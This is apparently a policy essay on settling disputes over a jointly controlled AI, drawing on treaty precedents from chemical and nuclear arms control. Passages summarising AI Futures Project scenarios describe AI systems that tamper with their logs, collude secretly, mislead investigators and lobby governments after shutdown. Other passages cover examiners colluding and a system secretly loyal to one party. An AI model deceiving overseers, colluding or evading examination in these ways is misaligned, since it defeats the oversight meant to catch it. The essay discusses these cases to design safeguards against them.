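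The case for a pause depends much less on the starting probability than the case for release does. With the false-alarm rate at 25%, an alarm has a 3% chance of being true if the starting probability is 1%, and a 26% chance if it is 10%. A pause that allows a useful test is justified in both cases, since its threshold is 2.3%. Release is unjustified at 3% and, at least compared with doing nothing, just about justified at 26%. The parties can therefore pause on a rough guess, but they shouldn't release anyone until test results have made the starting guess less important. The clause itself could state these standards in words, as courts do, requiring "a specific and checkable suspicion" for a pause and "clear and convincing evidence" for release.

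The parties will also disagree about B, and that problem is harder to solve. A party that thinks misalignment would be a nuisance might put B at 30, while one that fears extinction might put it at 3,000.

| Harm averted (B) | Threshold for a pause costing 5 | Threshold for release costing 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 14% | 77% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 3% |

At 14.4%, all three governments would accept a pause, though the first only barely, but they could not agree on release. They also disagree about C, since a government that dreads a new arms race will put the harm from release far above 100.

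If the AI is secretly loyal to one party, the parties can't resolve their disagreement on these terms. The favoured party gains from the misalignment, so for that party B is negative and no probability is high enough to justify acting. The thresholds would have to reflect the combined harm to all parties, and the parties would have to set them at the start, when none can be sure whether it will later raise an alarm or respond to one. That uncertainty gives each party a reason to choose moderate numbers. A party that already expects to pull ahead in AI will still push for an easy release from the agreement, so the bargaining won't be entirely fair.

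### Repeated alarms

If pausing requires little evidence, a hostile government could harass its rival with repeated false alarms. If each false pause does 5 units of harm, twenty of them do 100, as much as one mistaken release. The government could also time an alarm for a military crisis, when its rival most needed the joint successor.

Discounting the claims of a government that has raised false alarms before doesn't solve this. Even if it has raised so many that its alarms carry no information, the chance of misalignment is still the original 5%, which is above the 2.3% that justifies a pause with a useful test. By the fifth alarm, however, there may be nothing left to test. The parties could therefore require new evidence for each pause. A claimant that reported the same log entries again would be told what the last inquiry found, and the system would keep running.

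A government could get around that rule by reporting its evidence in small pieces, one at a time. Delaware law offers a partial solution. As Dhanawade and colleagues explain, the court in the Krafton case held the company to the reasons in its dismissal letters. The company could not switch to facts it had known at the time but left out. Facts it discovered later counted only if they alone would have been enough to justify the dismissals.

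A settlement could borrow the rule about withheld facts but should apply it more gently. A claimant could not use evidence it had withheld to get another automatic pause or its own release from the agreement, but investigators would still examine that evidence because the fault might be real. The stricter rule about later discoveries would be dangerous here because first accounts are often revised. Anthropic's account of its own models' break-ins changed within about six weeks, and an honest government's first description of a fault in a joint successor will probably be wrong too. Several faults that look minor separately may also have one serious cause, so investigators should consider new findings together with the old ones.

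The parties could also limit automatic pauses. Each party might get one a year on its word alone, and investigators would have to confirm that the evidence is genuine and new before any further pause. For repeat claimants, the clause could add a fee that rises with each alarm investigators find baseless, though any fee in effect raises the evidence threshold and will discourage some honest reports. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for the opposite abuse, in which a country commits a string of ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. They would impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that the country could no longer expect to commit the whole string without penalty.

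Rationing pauses could still go wrong. A government that wastes its pause on a pretext in January may find a real fault in June and have no pause left. It should never lose the right to an inquiry, which requires few resources, and investigators should be able to order a pause themselves if they find something alarming.

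## Who decides whether the claim is true

Rationing pauses, applying a standard of proof and ordering a party to hand over its logs all require a judge. In a settlement between two rival powers, there is no obvious choice of judge, because one government makes the claim, the other usually resists it, and both have a stake in the result.

The parties could judge the claim themselves, or leave the decision to a council of states, a group of neutral experts or other AI systems. The most important thing about each possible judge is who could stop it from upholding a true claim, and who could get it to uphold a false one.

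| Judge | Who can block a true alarm | Who can push through a false one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each party for itself | Nobody, though the others can ignore it | Any party |
| A council where each party has a veto | Any party that wants to keep the system | Nobody acting alone |
| A council that votes | A bloc big enough to withhold the votes | A bloc big enough to supply them |
| One party's complaint, unless a council votes to reject it | A bloc big enough to reject it | Any party whose friends can prevent the rejection |
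| Neutral experts | Whoever controls their access, budget or appointment | Whoever can plant or mislead enough of them |
| AI examiners | An accused AI that outwits the examiner or colludes with it | Whoever trained the examiner, or the examiner itself |

### Each party for itself

A party that judges for itself can act quickly, which matters if the alarm is true. But its judgement binds nobody else, so it can't stop the joint successor everywhere.

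On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites based on their own assessment that the Syrian government was responsible. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) were just arriving in the country. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets.

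OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack, so the three governments were very probably right about who did it. But being right didn't help them persuade the governments that doubted them in April 2018, when nobody else could check their assessment and Russia said the attack had been staged.

### A council where each party has a veto

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty gives most decisions to an Executive Council, which starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. Either country can also veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body.

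The dispute procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues is fast. A government that suspects another of cheating notifies that government, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused government must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. They chose short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

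Suppose China suspects that the United States is secretly training a banned system. The United States replies on time that the data centre forecasts the weather. China doesn't believe it and asks for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The site's owner would have to open it within 24 hours of the council approving the visit, but approval requires consensus and the United States withholds its consent. China then asks the council to find a violation. That also requires consensus, so the United States can block it.

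China could still take "Protective Actions", which the draft allows if a party has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These range from seizing chips to sabotage and military strikes. They should be a last resort, and the council reviews each one afterwards. If it finds that a strike was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can penalise the country responsible. But that finding also requires consensus, so China could veto a finding against its own attack.

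When the two powers accuse each other, the council can't inspect, convict or restrain either of them, so each judges the claim for itself. MIRI's *Summary* says the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". That is plausible when both members are assessing a third country, but it is hard to see how a council of two can be neutral when one member is the accused.

One reason for this design is that neither power would be likely to sign a treaty that let the other convict it. Another is that a veto stops a fabricated charge from becoming an official finding. Scher and colleagues also don't rely on the council alone. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, which run their own verification efforts. This makes it harder to fool either government, though it doesn't help them agree.

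The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Under the same draft, a medium-sized training run can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing, so it doesn't start if they disagree. Once the run has started, the technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour, but either government can veto the order and the run then continues. A settlement that copied the second rule would let any party that liked the joint successor keep it switched on.

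A veto does most harm when the shared AI is secretly loyal to one government, because that government can use the veto to protect it. The commission meant to settle disputes under the INF Treaty also depended on the accused party's agreement, and it sat idle for years.

### Inspections that go ahead unless the council objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* avoids this deadlock by making the inspection automatic and requiring a large majority to stop it.

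A state that has doubts about another can start by asking for an explanation. If it asks through the convention's Executive Council, the council forwards the question within 24 hours and the accused has ten days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for an expert report, then for a special session of the council, and after 60 days for a special session of all the members. The accuser can also skip these stages and demand a challenge inspection at any time.

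Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state sends its demand for an inspection to the OPCW's council and Director-General, along with the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection. The council then has 12 hours to stop it. Three quarters of all its members must vote to stop it, and they may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

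The council has 41 members, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote. If nine of those support the inspection, abstain or don't attend, the council can't stop it.

The accused may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the convention's annex on inspections gives it up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them into the site. After the inspectors report, the council considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If the accuser did, the council examines whether it should pay some of the cost of the inspection. The council doesn't have to make it pay, and the sum would be small for a great power.

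The challenge inspection looks like an excellent procedure, but as of July 2025 no state had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have preferred looser arrangements, under which the OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain. The British government itself invited the experts after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury.

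It isn't clear why states avoid challenge inspections, but several drawbacks could be discouraging them. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and the accused has several days to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim to have been cleared. These drawbacks would all apply to an alarm about a shared AI. The lack of abusive requests isn't evidence that the penalty for them works, since honest governments haven't made requests either.

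### Inspections that need a majority in favour

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes the opposite approach. Its inspection system is meant to deter secret tests and help resolve ambiguous events, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* explains. After a suspicious tremor, a state can ask for inspectors to search the area. The treaty's Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members have to vote in favour. Any 22 members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

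An inspection under this treaty is hard to start, but it is also fairly hard to stop once the inspectors are in the field. They send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has stiffer penalties for abuse than the Chemical Weapons Convention. If its Executive Council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council, for a period it chooses. These penalties are untested because the treaty isn't in force. A settlement over a shared AI shouldn't copy the suspension of the right to request inspections, since even a government that has lied before must be able to get an inquiry.

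The two rules differ most in their results when many members would rather not take sides. Suppose that in a council of 41, 15 members support the accuser, 15 support the accused and 11 abstain to avoid offending anyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the inspection goes ahead because at most 15 members vote to stop it. If the council instead required the same share of votes in favour as the test-ban treaty does, the accuser would need 25 votes and the inspection would be blocked, because only 15 members support it.

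A settlement between two powers could use either rule only if it brought in other countries, and those countries would have their own interests. Some would depend on the joint successor for their hospitals and factories. Others might welcome anything that took the superpowers' AI offline. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the harm from such interests by asking its council only whether a request is so plainly improper that nobody should look into it. A council of diplomats can probably answer that, but a vote is a much worse way to decide whether an AI has a hidden aim.

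### Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. It took this technical accusation through every formal stage available and lost. The American and Ukrainian governments replied that these were public health laboratories, and that the American money helped them handle dangerous germs safely. In March, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

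The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but a member state can call the others together to discuss a complaint. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. Russia called the second such meeting, which took place in Geneva in August and September 2022. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions, few other countries supported Russia's charges, and the meeting ended without a consensus.

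Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under the convention. It attached a dossier of about 310 pages and asked for a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

The Council reached a sensible result, because Russia had offered little evidence that the laboratories were doing anything unusual and had an obvious motive to justify a war it had already started. But the procedure would have given the same result if the charges had been true. Even if all ten abstainers had voted for an inquiry, the United States could have vetoed it.

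The charges probably helped Russia anyway. They occupied diplomats for most of a year, and the convention had no penalty for abusing its procedures. A pretextual claim about a joint successor could similarly help the claimant even if it was certain to fail, for instance by giving it an explanation for a restart it had already begun.

### The Iran deal's reversed veto

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions in return. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the return of UN sanctions in the Security Council. The negotiators solved the problem by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them, so that a veto could not block their return.

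Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could complain that it believed another was guilty of "significant non-performance". It did not have to prove the charge. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a new resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that vote failed, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism diplomats called snapback. Because any permanent member could veto the new resolution, the United States, Britain or France could ensure that its own complaint succeeded.

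On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He restored American sanctions without using snapback, although the country's right to use it was clearest then. The International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Trump objected that the most important limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles, and he cited documents about an earlier Iranian weapons programme that Israel had just made public. The inspectors' reports could not keep the United States in the deal or stop the sanctions from cutting off much of Iran's trade.

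From mid-2019 Iran openly exceeded the limits. In August 2020 the United States told the Security Council that it was triggering snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, most of them saying that a country that had left the deal couldn't use its procedures. The Council's president declined to put the matter to a vote. In September the United States announced that the UN sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

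When the United States still had the right to complain, in 2018, there had been no violation. There was a real one in 2020, but by then hardly anyone accepted that the United States could still complain. The negotiators had specified in great detail what a participant could do, but not when a country stopped being one. A settlement could face the same argument over a party that had suspended its obligations or given notice to leave, so the fallback clause should specify whether such a party can still raise an alarm.

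Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, while the deal's limit was 3.67%. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for that uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

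Russia and China called the procedure void. They argued that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute process and broken their own promises, and that the American exit had caused the crisis. In October, they and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. Some governments have since treated the sanctions as binding, and others as non-existent. The reversed veto prevented a deadlock in the Council, but the losing side still rejected the result.

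The Europeans also faced a deadline, because their right to trigger snapback would have lapsed on 18 October 2025. The date of their complaint had little to do with any new discovery about Iran. A fallback clause with an expiry date would encourage parties to raise doubtful alarms shortly before that date.

With only two parties, an ordinary veto lets either of them keep the joint successor running, and a reversed veto lets either of them stop it. The reversed veto suits a short pause but would be disastrous as a rule for leaving the settlement, because a party could leave just by falsely claiming to believe that the AI is misaligned. Snapback also had no time limit, so the sanctions would have stayed even if the complaint had turned out to be mistaken, which is another reason to give a pause a fixed end date.

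The parties might want to build a pause into the hardware, so that nobody could ignore it the way governments ignored the American announcement of 2020. Baker and colleagues warn that tools for checking compliance become dangerous when they can also enforce the rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. This would prevent one government from switching off another's chips on a whim, but it would bring back the veto. As a compromise, the neutral experts could supply the second approval.

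### Neutral experts and the people they depend on

Experts with no stake in the outcome are the natural choice to decide a question of fact. Chemical weapons inspectors are among the best-established examples, and they also show how much a neutral body depends on the states it monitors.

The OPCW's secretariat can't open an investigation on its own, even when allegations are credible. It has to wait for a state to ask, according to the Director-General's October statement to the council (OPCW, 2025). Its inspectors may also struggle to reach the site quickly. As of May 2025, 20 member states had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 51 hadn't named an airport or other point of entry where a team could arrive, according to OPCW figures.

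Members can also stop paying. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States hadn't paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW warned that it might have to pause its work destroying banned munitions in Syria. To discourage nonpayment, the test-ban treaty takes away a member's vote when its debts reach two years' contributions, although the text published by the CTBTO makes an exception for members that can't pay for reasons beyond their control. But a country that wanted to cripple an inquiry might be willing to lose its vote.

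States can also abolish a body whose findings they dislike. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed in November. The following June the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW itself the power to assign blame. That vote restored a way to assign blame after seven months, but a settlement with only two members has no majority that could override an objecting member.

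### Outside assessors inside the AI companies

In late 2026, leading AI companies began keeping outside experts on their premises permanently. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that had studied the speed of Anthropic's research, access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

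OpenAI followed in November with four groups, an arrangement it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The groups are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work inside. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

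Experts already inside have a big advantage over inspectors who have to fly in. They know what the system normally does, so they can recognise a change, and nobody has 108 hours to hide evidence before they can look. They could also notice a fault that no government had reported, so finding the truth would depend less on anyone's motives for raising an alarm.

These assessors have less power than bank examiners, however. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, because their powers come from the law. The assessors work at a company's invitation and see only what it has agreed to show them. This may be a reasonable start for a company's own models. In a settlement, though, the country hosting the joint successor could use a narrow agreed scope to keep the experts away from anything it had planted, and a delay in publication could make a warning come too late. The treaty would have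 to give the experts access to every copy and every log, and both governments would need to receive the findings at the same time.

Inspectors who share an office with the engineers for years may come to see things as the engineers do. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years for a somewhat similar reason, to keep the staff changing. The limit has made it hard to retain specialised skills, and in 2024 the OPCW's members allowed it to rehire former inspectors. Losing skilled inspectors would be a bigger problem for a settlement on AI, because few people can examine an advanced system.

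### AI systems as examiners

Human experts may lack the speed or ability to examine a system much more capable than they are. The obvious alternative is to have AIs do it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, describes how this might go.

In the story, a leaked memo suggests that an American company's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. The Department of Energy supervises and runs several copies of each model, cut off from the model's other copies to prevent collusion. It gives these copies the complete memories and logs of both models. In a week the two AIs carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise.

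Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 altered its logs before the examination began, and it draws attention to everything that looks suspicious about Elara-3. The human scientists can't tell which AI to believe. The White House has to act on a judgement that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and orders it shut down.

The Chinese government has a redacted version of the report, and its researchers ask their own model, Deep-1, to help them interpret it. Deep-1 is also misaligned and has secretly allied itself with a stolen copy of Agent-4, so it nudges the researchers towards doubting the result. Most are unsure but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two, and that the United States condemned it for refusing to support American dominance. Chinese leaders find this easy to believe because they already think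 the United States wants to rule the world. They still freeze their copies of Agent-4 as a precaution against sabotage, but keep them in case they change their minds.

The scenario is useful because every step is a failure that a settlement could try to prevent. Sealed copies of the logs would have exposed the tampering. China might have trusted the finding more if its own scientists had been present and seen the full report. The government reading the report shouldn't have relied on an AI that nobody had examined. But a scenario isn't evidence that events would go this way, and the writer chose how clever each machine would be.

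The project also gives a reason for optimism: the facts support an honest examiner, and a false story must contain a gap somewhere. But somebody has to find the gap and convince others that it is there.

A settlement would also leave fewer examiners to choose from. The scenario has several advanced models, whereas the parties to a settlement have retired theirs. The most capable examiner available may be the joint successor itself, or an earlier copy that shares its faults. Each side could keep and guard a few older, weaker systems that it built itself. These might miss a subtle deception, but they would be less likely to share the joint successor's aims.

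### Whether the shared AI may give evidence in its own case

The joint successor will know more about the disputed events than anyone else, so its account is useful to investigators, but it also has the most to lose. It will deny being misaligned whether or not it is, so its denial is not evidence either way. A confession is better evidence, but still weak. Investigators can draw one out with leading questions, and a system that wanted its owners to fight might falsely confess that one of them had planted a loyalty in it.

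The investigators could accept anything the joint successor tells them that they can check without trusting it. Suppose it says that one government's engineers altered a training file on 3 March. The investigators can compare that file with the sealed copy, and if the two differ, it doesn't matter who pointed out the change. If the successor says only that those engineers seemed hostile, the investigators should disregard the statement.

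The system also shouldn't be allowed to argue its case in private. In the scenario, Agent-4 writes to the leaders of several dozen countries that it was shut down because it wouldn't be a tool of American power. More than a dozen of those countries end up running it. During an inquiry, the joint successor should discuss the dispute only with the investigators, and both governments should get the full transcript.

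Keeping the shared AI out of the inquiry's routine work would be harder. If it runs the investigators' computers, searches the logs for them or summarises their drafts for ministers, it can influence the result without giving any evidence, as Deep-1 does. The investigators would need separate equipment and simpler software, which would slow them down.

### Choosing the judges before there is a dispute

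The parties should choose their judges when they set the standards of proof, before either knows which side of a dispute it will be on. Once a dispute begins, each will want judges who agree with it.

The OPCW keeps lists of laboratories qualified to analyse samples from an investigation, and updates the lists after each round of proficiency tests. A settlement could test its experts in a similar way by giving them AI models to examine, some with a planted loyalty and some without. The test must include sound models, because otherwise an examiner who condemned every model would get a perfect score. The same test would work for AI examiners, unless they recognised it as a test.

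An inspector who passes the test is skilled but may not be independent. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body help governments maintain lists of inspectors in advance, and that both the accuser and the accused approve each team. That keeps out obvious partisans. But an accused government could reject everyone, so each side should be allowed only a few objections. The body would then draw names from those left.

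The number of judges who must agree matters as much as who they are. Suppose a panel has three teams, and each independently applies a test like the earlier one, which flags 70% of misaligned systems and 10% of sound ones. The first figure in each cell is the share of true alarms the panel would uphold, and the second is the share of false alarms it would uphold.

| Teams that must find misalignment | Three honest teams | One team always says the system is sound | One team always says it is misaligned |
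| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 97% / 27% | 91% / 19% | 100% / 100% |
| Any two | 78% / 3% | 49% / 1% | 91% / 19% |
| All three | 34% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 49% / 1% |

If all three teams must agree, one team loyal to the favoured government can block every true alarm, and if any one team is enough, a corrupt team can push through every false one. Requiring two of the three prevents any single team from deciding the outcome alone. If the teams are honest, this rule raises the chance that an alarm is true from the 14% in the earlier example to more than four in five for alarms the panel upholds. But if one team is corrupt and always finds misalignment, fewer than half of the upheld alarms are true.

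The figures also hold only if the teams' mistakes are independent, so the parties should choose teams with different methods as well as different nationalities.

The number of teams that must agree can depend on the step being taken. One team's finding could be enough to extend a pause, while two teams would have to agree before the parties replaced the system or anyone was released from the agreement.

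Even well-chosen judges eventually have to be replaced, and a government can block their replacements. The World Trade Organization's appeals court needed three judges to hear a case, and every member had to approve each appointment. The United States refused to approve any new judges because it thought the court had exceeded its powers, and from December 2019 the court could no longer hear new appeals. A settlement could prevent this by keeping each judge in office until a successor is ready. To prevent a funding crisis like the OPCW's, it could require both governments to pay several years of the panel's budget in advance, into an account that neither can freeze.

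## What the claimant may do after raising an alarm

If the judges uphold an alarm, what the parties then do about the joint successor largely determines whether lying benefits the claimant. A sincere claimant wants the fault removed, while an opportunist wants its own AI back. If a successful alarm leads to a repair but not to a private restart, the sincere claimant gets what it asked for, and the opportunist gets only an unnecessary repair.

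The parties could pause the shared AI, return to an earlier version that all of them had accepted, or build a replacement together. Each party could also restart its own AI at the same time as the others, under mutual inspection.

### Repairs that keep the settlement in place

A pause stops the joint successor from doing further harm while investigators look for the fault, which is most of what a sincere claimant needs in the first weeks. It doesn't give an opportunist its own AI, but it may still help a party whose rival depends more on the shared system. If a month's pause does 2 units of harm to one country and 12 to its rival, the less dependent country might raise a false alarm to weaken the other. A pause could also make a secret restart easier to hide, since the parties would probably use the joint successor to help watch one another's data centres. Human inspectors should therefore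 visit more often while it is off. A pause doesn't repair the system, and it won't stop copies the system has already hidden elsewhere.

Returning to an earlier version of the AI removes any fault introduced since then. If the parties have kept a sealed copy, they could probably have it running within days, and a claimant who raised a false alarm to gain an advantage would still get only a shared system. But if the fault is older than the copy, the remedy fails and the claimant is left with a less capable AI that has the same bad aims.

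Some parties might want an older version even if the current one has no fault. In the drought example, country B's weight fell from 50% to 25% after A's forecast came true. If returning to the original version also restored the equal weights, B could double its influence by alleging a fault, an incentive that fixed weights would remove.

A jointly built replacement can remove even a fault that goes back to the start of training. But it might take years, and the parties would have to rely on backup systems or an older copy in the meantime. It could also need far more computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, says in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that a good alignment method might be ten times less efficient than the usual ones. The parties should keep enough spare computing power to use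 such a method. They also shouldn't let the suspected system help design the new one, since that is how Consensus-1 went wrong.

An opportunist gets no private AI from a replacement project, but it does get a chance to renegotiate. A country that regretted its terms could allege a fault and then refuse to approve the new system until the others offered it more. The fallback clause should therefore keep the old terms unless everyone agrees to change them. Even then, the project will fail if the parties no longer trust one another enough to build one together, and reactivation may be the only remedy.

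### Restarting at the same time

Much of the value of reactivation comes from restarting before anyone else. In the running example, staying with a sound joint successor is worth 100 to a party and leaving is worth 115, so the exit gain is 15. Suppose that an upheld alarm instead lets every party restart on the same day, with inspectors from each side in the other's data centres. The claimant would have competitors from the start, so leaving might be worth only 80. Its exit gain would then be 80 − 100 = −20, so a government that knew the system was sound would lose 20 by lying, even if raising the alarm had no other downside.

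Charging 35 for an alarm would have the same effect on a liar as a simultaneous restart, since 115 − 35 is also 80. But the restart is much better for an honest claimant. A party that leaves a misaligned system on its own escapes only part of the harm, so its exit is worth −100 in the earlier model. If it also had to pay 35 to leave, an honest party would speak up only if it thought misalignment was more than 24% likely. When all the parties restart together, they also switch off the joint successor everywhere. If that removes the danger, leaving is worth 80 whether or not the system is misaligned, and an honest party speaks up once it thinks the probability of misalignment is above 20/300, or about 7%.

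The exception is a party that will be ready before the others. Starting on the same day doesn't remove the eighteen-month lead of a country that can rebuild in six months when its rival needs two years. A party that has prepared in secret may need hardly any time at all, and a party with a private breakthrough keeps it. These values are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Party | Value of leaving alone | Value if all restart together | Exit gain if all restart together |
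| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary party | 115 | 80 | −20 |
| Party that rebuilds much faster | 140 | 110 | 10 |
| Party with a private breakthrough | 160 | 120 | 20 |
| Party that has prepared in secret | 170 | 135 | 35 |

Everyone except the ordinary party still gains by lying, though less than before. To deter all of them from lying, the parties would have to charge just over 35 for an alarm, instead of just over 70. At a charge of 35, an honest ordinary party would have to think there was about an 18% chance that the AI was misaligned before it raised an alarm.

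The parties could narrow the gap further by limiting the faster country to a small amount of computing power until the slower one catches up, or by lending the slower one engineers and chips. Inspectors could enforce such a limit at the sites they know about, but not at undiscovered data centres.

A simultaneous restart is hardest on the slowest party. If leaving is worth only 40 to that party, its exit gain is −60, and it will stay silent about any risk below 20% even when raising an alarm carries no penalty. Such a party needs to be able to ask for a pause or a repair without triggering a restart.

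### Plan A's hostage computers

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains a harsher way to take away a head start. It describes a deal called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. The United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's researchers are doing, but the two don't share an AI. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects such a deal to fall apart eventually, as New START did, so the parties can't let it drag on for fifty years.

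If the deal collapsed, the countries would resume the race with far more computers than they had when they stopped. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that under Plan A the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A burst of AI self-improvement that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks in 2033, or about a day in 2040. A settlement would have a similar problem, because a party that restarted its own AI could use the hardware that had been running the joint successor.

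Plan A deals with this by giving each country a way to disable its rival's new computers. Kokotajlo describes two methods and recommends using both. One is to design the chips so that they work only while they receive a code from the rival country. China could switch off American chips by no longer sending the code, and the United States could do the same to Chinese ones. The other method is cruder but harder to get around. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips rather than surrender them. Neither country would then have to risk a world war by firing missiles at the other's territory.

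In a settlement, this arrangement would take away most of what an opportunist hopes to gain, because the new computers would be destroyed when it left. But a party whose alarm was true would also lose its computers, along with everything in its economy that depended on them. It would at least shut down the dangerous AI, provided the AI ran nowhere else. If the destruction left each party with 0 in the model, the exit gain would be −100, and an honest government would stay silent until it thought misalignment was more than 33% likely. Kokotajlo wants the losses to be high so that governments act only to prevent something even worse. That makes sense for a last resort, but it leaves a government that thinks misalignment is 15% likely with no action worth taking.

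The destruction would also weaken China more than the United States. Under Plan A, each country keeps a store of computing power that its rival can't destroy, equal to what it had before the deal. According to Forethought, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after the destruction. A Chinese government with a true alarm would therefore have good reason to hesitate, while an American government that wanted to leave would have less to fear.

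Davidson mainly doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters a country from launching nuclear weapons, but under Plan A it protects the cheat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. As one fix, Davidson considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would be a strange safeguard for a settlement whose parties are arguing about whether they can trust an AI. Kokotajlo concedes that rivals might not carry out the threat if they thought things would probably turn out fine, but he still considers Plan A much safer than the race he expects without it.

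Other critics worry that a government might destroy the computers too readily. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes before a government resorts to destruction. In one episode of the plan's scenario, American experts think a Chinese company's research is dangerous and Chinese regulators disagree, so the two presidents threaten each other until both agree to ban it. The discussion that follows the critique adds that a country might destroy everyone's computers for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because its own economy depended less on them. No signal shows that an AI has become dangerous as clearly as radar shows a missile launch. A government could therefore use a claim of misalignment as a pretext to cripple its rival, as well as to leave the agreement. The plan's creators replied that they had debated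 how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that such exposed computers would tempt countries to strike first, and that a country might destroy them in response to a false alarm. By the plan's own analysis, as Friedman reports it, the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, so this danger isn't remote. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, reversible concessions and outside bodies to settle disputes.

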